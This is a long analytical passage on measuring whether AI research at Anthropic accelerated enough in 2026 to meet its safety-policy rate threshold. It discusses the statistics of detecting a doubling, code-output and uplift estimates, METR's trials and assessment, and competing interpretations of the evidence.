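### How long does a doubling take to detect?

Some simple statistics show how much data a company would need. Assume that the baseline is known to be 13.6 points a year and that progress really has doubled, to 27.2. Assume also that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because some are better than expected and some worse. The standard error of a slope is

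scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the average date).

Three models released at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 years have an average release date of 0.2 years, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.08. With a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5 / √0.08, or about 5.3 points a year. That is 0.39 times the baseline rate, so the 95% range for the measured ratio is 2 plus or minus 0.76. The table includes a second column for a scatter of 3 points.

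| New models | Time covered | Measured ratio, scatter of 1.5 | Measured ratio, scatter of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 years | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 years | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 6 | 1 year | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

After five months and three models, the company could tell that progress had probably sped up, but not whether the rate had risen by a fifth or nearly tripled. Releasing twice as many models in the same five months would barely narrow this range. Waiting for the rest of the year would narrow it much more, because the error in an estimated slope is inversely proportional to the time covered, but by then the models would have gained 27 points, equal to two years of progress at the old pace.

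Even a year of data wouldn't settle whether the ratio is at least 2. If the true ratio is exactly 2, half of all measurements will fall below it, however much data the company collects. To be confident that the pace had at least doubled, a company would need to measure a ratio of about 2.3 with six models over a year, or about 2.8 with three models over five months. A company that treats the threshold as crossed only when the evidence is conclusive has therefore raised it, perhaps unintentionally.

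These ranges are optimistic in one respect, because they assume that models scatter randomly around a straight line. If the pace hasn't changed, but a one-off improvement the size of Mythos Preview's puts the last of the three models 5.8 points above the trend, the fitted slope is about 28 points a year. That is a ratio of 2.1, so a single jump would look like a doubling of the pace. If the improvement is permanent and three more models follow in the old pattern, giving six models over a year with the last four all 5.8 points higher, the ratio is still about 1.5. Uncertainty about the baseline would widen all the ranges a little.

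Ho and colleagues were more hopeful about how quickly an acceleration could be detected. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when it affected all models. But they counted an acceleration as detected as soon as the estimated ratio passed a cut-off, which makes false alarms common. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Noise was the main obstacle, and an eightfold increase in it made detection take about four times as long.

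They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A false-alarm rate of 38% is tolerable for that purpose but would be far too high for a threshold that halts development. Anthropic can avoid the wait by declaring that it expects a doubling, but the decision then rests on a forecast, and the slope is only part of the evidence for that forecast.

### Baselines, unreleased models and tuned benchmarks

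A company also has to decide which past period to use as the baseline. On the public ECI, a threshold set at twice the pace of non-reasoning models would be 12 points a year, while one set at twice the pace of reasoning models would be 28. The industry's best models have been improving at 14 points a year, which is above the first threshold but only half the second. A long baseline that covers both periods would give a threshold between the two, depending on how many months of each it includes.

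The company also has to decide whose progress to measure. Anthropic's slope tracks its own models, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the field by catching up. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that this happened. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored about 150, three points below the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, took the lead with 162.5. Between those dates, Anthropic's best public score rose at about 23 points a year, and the industry's best at about 17.

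Fable 5's score was close to the industry-wide trend. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 reaches about 161.7 by June 2026, less than a point below Fable 5's score. Todd had reported in the spring that outside estimates put Mythos Preview itself roughly on the public trend, but a reader pointed out that those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own AECI data, so they were not an independent check.

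Catching up might still matter for safety, because the company's models are getting more dangerous at the faster pace and its safeguards have to keep up. But early in a catch-up, the company can use methods that others have already found, so its faster progress then is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it is in front.

Release dates also introduce error. A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, and Mowshowitz suspected that Mythos Preview had a longer delay than usual before its evaluation. At the old pace, dating a model a month later reduces its lead over the trend by 1.1 points. The effect on a slope measured over a short period is larger. A doubled pace adds 10.9 points in 0.4 years, but if the company holds back the last model for one more month, the same gain appears to take 0.48 years, and the apparent ratio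 of the new pace to the old falls from 2 to about 1.7.

A company measuring its own rate of progress should date each model by when it was ready for internal use, and include models it never releases. It can do this from its own records, but outsiders see only the released models.

Even with the right dates, the record stops at the last finished model. Anthropic noted in discussing Mythos Preview that the slope leading up to a model reflects the tools people used to build it, and that the model's own effect on research will show only in its successors. The slope is therefore always at least one generation out of date, which could mean several months.

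The choice of benchmarks can change the ratio as much as the choice of dates. A single number can't capture everything that models do, and Ho and colleagues found that models from different companies depart from their predicted scores in systematic ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. This is probably because each company trains its models hardest on the skills it cares about most.

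How much an index speeds up depends on the weight it gives each skill. Suppose a company's models had been improving by 10 points a year in every skill, and now improve by 30 points a year in coding and still by 10 in everything else. An index that is half coding now rises by 20 points a year, which is 2 times its earlier rate. The ratio is 2.5 if coding makes up three-quarters of the index, and 1.5 if it makes up one quarter. A real index doesn't take a simple average like this, but it has the same weakness. Under Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

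Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. It used the tests its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this was a form of selection. Its staff are presumably also trying to raise the models' scores on those tests, so the AECI may rise faster than the models' general ability even if nobody intends to inflate it. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than the public one, and he preferred it because those skills matter most for speeding up AI research.

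That is a fair reason to use such an index as an early warning. But Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate" capabilities, and a doubling in the skills a company trains for hardest may be well short of a doubling overall. The company could guard against this by fixing a list of benchmarks in advance and reporting the ratio separately for skills it has not specifically trained. It would still have to add new tests as the old ones saturate, and each addition could shift the slope again.

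## How can faster progress be traced to AI itself?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make AI's contribution to faster progress a condition of their rate thresholds, but a rise in the rate of progress doesn't show what caused it.

The cause of faster progress matters because it affects how long the acceleration is likely to last. A company that speeds up by buying chips or hiring staff can continue only while it has money and can find more of them. A new training method may bring only one large jump. If AI is doing the research, though, recursive self-improvement could keep the pace rising.

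Some causes of faster progress are hard to separate even in principle. Todd found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Better models bring in more customers, and their payments fund the computing power to train better models. This loop would speed up progress even if people did all the research.

The timing of a speed-up can rule out some explanations. Anthropic's engineers each produced about as much code per day in 2024 as in 2021, so AI coding help is a poor explanation for the industry-wide speed-up that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024. Since 2025, code output and capability have both risen quickly, so timing is much less useful for identifying the cause. A stronger model scores higher on benchmarks and writes more code, so both measures can rise together even if the extra code contributes nothing to the next model.

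Tracing faster progress to AI requires linking four quantities. The first is the amount of code people produce, which is the easiest to count. The second is task speed, or how much sooner they finish a given piece of work. The third is researcher uplift, which covers everything a researcher does, including deciding which experiment to run. The fourth is the rate of progress, which the thresholds are about. A large gain in one quantity can lead to only a small gain in the next.

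### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks. People probably did not type the other 20%, since that would mean typing 1.6 times as much as in 2024. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and lines that its system failed to attribute. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects to such figures more generally, because nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers. Someone who designs a program and has AI type it out could reach 90%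 and finish barely sooner.

The eightfold figure at least measures output, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, and they probably did little to improve the next model.

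*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company published these numbers a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, and that some observers suspected hype. A motive like that wouldn't make the count wrong, and Anthropic published its caveat with the count. But outsiders can't inspect the code to judge the value of the extra lines.

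### Timing tasks with and without AI

A randomised trial gives much better evidence of causation than the amount of code written. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

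| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| later trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI did speed developers up more than it had in early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

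The main problem was selection bias. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove others away. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

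A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI doubles the developer's speed. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.11 times.

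Even the doubling might overstate AI's effect, because without AI the developer might never have done the two long tasks. AI can make someone ten times as fast at a job that is hardly worth doing. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a May survey by asking separately about speed and value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

Measurements of task time had also become unreliable, because developers often turned to something else while an agent worked. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

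METR's November pilot avoided much of this because it compared two models on a single task, so no one could hold back the tasks best suited to AI or had to work without it.

AI's contribution also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each release, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The test's goal and scoring are fixed in advance, which suits AI, whereas the developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and the AI lacked that knowledge. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training.

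### From faster coding to researcher uplift

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and half of them go on coding. If AI makes coding g times as fast, the project takes

50 + 50/g hours.

If a researcher's project takes 100 hours and half of that is coding, doubling the coding speed cuts the total to 75 hours, and coding eight times as fast cuts it to about 56. Even infinitely fast coding would leave the other 50 hours of work, so the researcher's output can at most double. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a version of it, since its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

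The limit of 2 assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, but researchers can change the mix. If code takes almost no effort to write, they might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this flexibility to argue that Anthropic's eightfold code implies a researcher uplift above 2. Kwa's basic model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

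output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, output rises by M^β. With half the time on coding and eight times the code, that is √8, or about 2.8.

Under the fixed mix of the 100-hour project, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before, but they have produced eight times as much. Either code can partly substitute for other kinds of work, or they are writing a lot of code that isn't worth having. Kwa's argument relies on the first explanation, and most of the objections to it amount to the second.

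If researchers do divide their time sensibly, it hardly matters how easily code replaces other work. Economists measure this with an elasticity, where a higher number means easier replacement:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding and would have needed an enormous speed-up per hour to write eight times as much code, whereas if it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding and need a much smaller speed-up. The two effects nearly cancel at a factor of eight. Anthropic could narrow the range further by reporting how much time its researchers now spend on code. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and got an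 uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

The result is more sensitive to how useful each line of code is. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code. But a sudden increase in barely useful code could also explain that jump.

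Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, accepted that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argued, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa is also unsure about the share of time spent coding, and chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. The basic formula gives these uplifts:

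| Time spent coding before AI | 8 times the code | 4.4 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| one half | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

An uplift above 2 therefore requires either that most of the eightfold increase is real or that researchers used to spend well over half their time coding. Relying on the average increase also overstates the uplift if some staff gained much more than others. If half the staff wrote as much code as before and the other half wrote 15 times as much, the average increase would be eightfold, but the average uplift would be about 2.4 instead of 2.8. The count also covers everyone who contributes code, including some who build products for customers, which does little for research.

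One strong reason to think the uplift might be higher is that Kwa's main estimate includes only AI's effect on coding. If AI also makes people 1.3 times as productive at the rest of their work, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. That seems reasonable as a guess, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily when deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold, since modest changes in the assumptions move it below 2.

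### From researcher uplift to the rate of progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple assumption is that, with computing power fixed, software progress varies with the square root of research labour:

speed of software progress = (effective labour)^0.5.

To double the speed, a company then needs four times the effective labour, because √4 = 2.

The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. Cotra also uses 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, so doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. Past spending is little help in choosing between these exponents, because companies pay staff largely in shares and get some of their computing power through partnerships whose prices may not reflect the market.

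On Greenblatt's numbers, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. Kwa compares this with Anthropic's statement, in the April system card for Mythos Preview, that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of progress. The two are compatible, but the comparison leaves out training computation. In Anthropic's 2024 arithmetic, better software made up about 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale, so a 1.77-fold software speed-up makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. On the same arithmetic, doubling the overall pace requires a 2.7-fold software speed-up, which is the figure used in the last column of the table.

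| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | about 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | about 7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | about 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | about 4 |

Cotra argues that even this is too little once the faster pace has lasted a while. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. At the old pace, hiring and extra chips made up for this. At a doubled pace, hiring can't keep up, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, though it could be much higher or lower.

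### Testing what researchers report

A company can easily ask its researchers every month how much faster they have become with AI. The question is hard to answer because they have to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI.

METR's first trial is the best direct test of people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. Inexperience with AI tools partly explains this result, but that explanation applies less to people at an AI company.

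In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most work people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's research on overestimates as one reason.

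If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor as METR's developers, the actual gain would be about 2.7-fold rather than fourfold. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the people, the tools and the question were different.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written by Greenblatt in April, makes a much larger correction. Greenblatt thought that reasonably informed employees who had considered the matter in detail would put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This measure treats AI as making each researcher faster at everything. A tenfold acceleration helps more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people can't finish a day's thinking in a tenth of a day.

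The pace of progress provides a rough check on these figures. With Greenblatt's exponent and the 60% share for software, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.5 about 1.15 times as fast. Anthropic's phrase "well short of" doubling fits 1.15 comfortably and doesn't clearly exclude 1.7. The company has not published the method behind its statement.

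Later reports suggested that the low estimates were too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, while the autumn system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 or more. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models. Cotra remarked that this closely matched the tenfold uplift that a sustained doubling might need. The match is encouraging, but it is between an informal self-report and the output of a rough model, either of which could be wrong by a factor of two.

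Self-reports are probably more useful for tracking changes in uplift than for measuring its level. If the same people overestimate by about the same factor each time, a rise from 4 to 12 still means their uplift has tripled. Such comparisons require asking comparable people the same question, so an informal figure from November can't safely be compared with a poll from March.

### Who gets the credit for more experiments?

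Even a perfect measure of uplift would not show how much of an acceleration AI had caused, because companies are adding computing power at the same time. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year without any change in labour. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would move about five times as fast, but AI would account for a factor of only 2. That would just meet Anthropic's threshold, because the added computing power raises the pace the company would expect without AI.

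Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers' speed and the computing power for experiments rise together. When researchers speed up, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power, because the extra speed is wasted if they have to wait for chips. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for experiments.

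The share of a speedup attributed to AI also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose AI triples effective labour and the company triples its computing power for experiments. The extra labour alone would make research 1.83 times as fast, and the extra computing power alone would make it 1.64 times as fast. Together they make it three times as fast, a gain of 200%, which is more than the sum of the separate gains of 83% and 64%.

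| How to count AI's share | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| add AI first | 0.83 of the gain of 2 | 42% |
| split the exponents | 0.55 of the total | 55% |
| take AI away at the end | 3 falls to 1.64, a loss of 1.36 out of 2 | 68% |

People who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether AI caused most of the acceleration. For example, if a company bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, some people could credit AI with all of the acceleration, including the part that came from the chips.

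The dispute has limited bearing on Anthropic's threshold, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a "substantial part" of the doubling, and 42% would probably qualify. It matters more for deciding what governments should restrict. Tadepalli concludes that if experiments play a large role, the case is stronger for rules limiting the computing power companies devote to research.

Better records would settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. Regular figures on the computing power used for experiments would show whether it had grown in step with uplift, but they wouldn't reveal the exponent. To estimate that, a company would have to vary the inputs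 on purpose, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more chips or an older model for a few months. Few companies in a race would volunteer for that, and METR has already found that developers are reluctant to give up AI for half their tasks when paid $50 an hour.

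## What happened when Anthropic's rate threshold was tested in 2026?

Anthropic first had to apply its July threshold in earnest between August and November 2026. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November, it determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

### August: just under a factor of two

On August 14, five weeks after the revised threshold took effect, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers February to July. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Models had saturated its best task-based tests.

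Anthropic also reported leading indicators of its pace of research, a kind of evidence METR (2026) had urged it to provide in May. Anthropic concluded that the indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which makes it a counterfactual speed-up.

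According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" into July. Both beliefs could be true. For example, a new training method could raise the pace for a few months, and its gains could run out just as AI's help becomes large enough to sustain the faster pace.

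METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator.

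"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a number further from the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The older trend on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, was about 15 points a year, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that trend would be less than half a point a year, and the margin of error on a single model's score is several times larger.

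Anthropic's conclusion was easier to defend than its wording. On November 5, METR published its review of this part of the report. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had reacted similarly to the February report, accepting that the risk was very low but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained more broadly that Anthropic conceded a version of his objections at several points in the August report but left its conclusions unchanged.

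### October and early November: warnings to investors

Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic next commented on the threshold in the paperwork for its stock-market listing. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the serious risks to its business, and investors can sue over misleading omissions.

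Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the listing, on October 26, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

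Anthropic appears to have missed an acceleration when it analyzed Claude Mythos 5 in June. The company concluded that its progress was continuing along the old trend after a single jump. METR has since dated the start of the faster pace to October 2025, eight months before that analysis.

### November 5: METR's estimate

METR published its wider findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its review of the Risk Report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models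 for free, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out that the judgment covered only well-specified tasks. This matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at choosing research directions or judging ambiguous results, their aggregate capabilities could be improving less than twice as fast.

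The main public evidence is the slope of the AECI since October 2025, divided by its earlier slope:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| main estimate on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval around 1.9 is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster since October 2025, but it leaves unclear whether they have risen at least twice as fast. Treating the interval loosely as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. The range across other analyses is more worrying because it includes a ratio of 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration. The uncertainty therefore comes from the analyst's choices as well as random noise.

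METR offered two explanations for why the ratio was lower when all developers were included. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would suggest that part of the apparent acceleration is an error. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. In that case the lower ratio might reflect other companies' habits, and 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic.

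Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had given in the system card for one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that harder to believe. An outsider who had tracked every public release would have underestimated the acceleration.

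### How much of it was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Like Anthropic, it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) pointed out that METR had cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

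Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. Even the full evidence did not settle the matter, because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted material. Researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine the evidence.

Figures Anthropic published in its June report on automating AI research provide a partial check on timing. According to Anthropic, its engineers began to produce code faster in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and faster again in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The index had already started to rise faster in October 2025, so the 2026 change can't have started the acceleration. It could have helped sustain it, which is roughly what METR and Anthropic believe happened.

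The interviews gave mixed support to this account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report. Two of them cited hiring, which one ranked as the top cause and the other as one of the top two. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted. People who work on the models every day are better placed than outsiders to judge what has made their work faster, but they evidently disagree about it.

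### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra concluded that the threshold had been met. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She argued that Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause, and that METR had found a pace about twice the old one and thought AI was responsible for most of the increase.

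This reading probably fits one of the policy's two baselines better than the other. Version 3.4 also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions. If factors other than AI have raised the company's pace, they have raised this second baseline too.

Let the old pace be 1, let r be the current pace, and let q be AI's share of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, the pace without AI would be

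1 + (1 − q) × (r − 1).

With METR's central figures, r is 2 and q is 0.8, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. The current pace is then about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Other combinations give different answers:

| Current pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Pace without AI | Counterfactual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
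| 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Read literally, the threshold requires a value of at least 2 in both the first and last columns. METR's central estimates meet that requirement only in the first. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet the threshold. Multiplying the contributions instead of adding them lowers the required pace to about 2.4 times the old one, which is still above METR's central estimate.

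However, the literal reading would make another of the policy's conditions redundant. The policy also requires that automation could plausibly explain "a substantial part" of the doubling, but if progress had to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, AI would have to supply the whole doubling. Anthropic may have meant something looser by its first baseline, such as a continuation of the old trend. On that interpretation, Cotra's conclusion follows from METR's central estimate, though only just, since "about twice" is as likely to be slightly under 2 as slightly over.

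So people could accept every number in METR's report and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Even with more data on the pace of progress, they could not resolve this unless Anthropic specified what its first baseline holds fixed, in particular whether it includes staff and computing power added since the old trend.

### A late arrival of reasoning models?

One sceptical explanation came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments that was still active after METR's report. Nostalgebraist argues that when the industry's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, the acceleration was really OpenAI's, as the company was introducing reasoning models. OpenAI's models led the field at the time, so the industry's trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress accelerated by about the same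 amount, but not until late 2025.

On this account, two companies each doubled their pace once, at different times, rather than the industry's best models doubling their pace twice and reaching four times the original trend. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning that trained models to reason.

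The pattern is suggestive and visible in the public ECI, without Anthropic's private data. The dates fit less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. Anthropic might have expanded this kind of training only later that year, but outsiders can't easily check that. METR could check, because Anthropic gave it data on reinforcement learning and on training computation in each domain. After seeing those data, METR still guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration.

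However, METR's guess is about the *current* acceleration, so nostalgebraist could be right about how it started. Reasoning training might have raised Anthropic's pace in late 2025, and AI might have helped keep it high in 2026. That would also fit Anthropic's view that something other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up.

The answer also affects the baseline. If Anthropic used the faster, reasoning-based pace as the baseline, the threshold would rise to about four times the original pace, far above any pace METR has published.

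### A jump and a smaller acceleration?

A second sceptical reading is that the pace has increased but has probably not doubled. Dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph of AECI scores without METR's trend lines and with other trend lines. METR's data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview and a moderate acceleration afterwards, with a slope about 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raises that ratio to 1.69. The data count against a one-off jump followed by a return to the old pace.

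A one-time jump in capability is hard to separate from a lasting increase in pace. METR's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year. That gain could come from a steady pace all year, or from half a year at the old pace (about 8 points), a jump of 9 points, and half a year at 1.63 times the old pace (about 12 points). The total is the same at the end of the year, but the expected gain for the following year is 29 points in the first case and about 25 in the second.

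Mythos Preview's greater size could explain the jump. If better algorithms had caused the jump instead, Claude Opus 4.7, released days later, should presumably have benefited too, unless Anthropic used unusually little computation to train it.

Models in the Opus family have since improved at nearly 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. Dprkay suspects that the smaller Opus models are catching up because Anthropic trains them partly on the outputs of Mythos models. If so, Opus can't keep improving this fast, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones.

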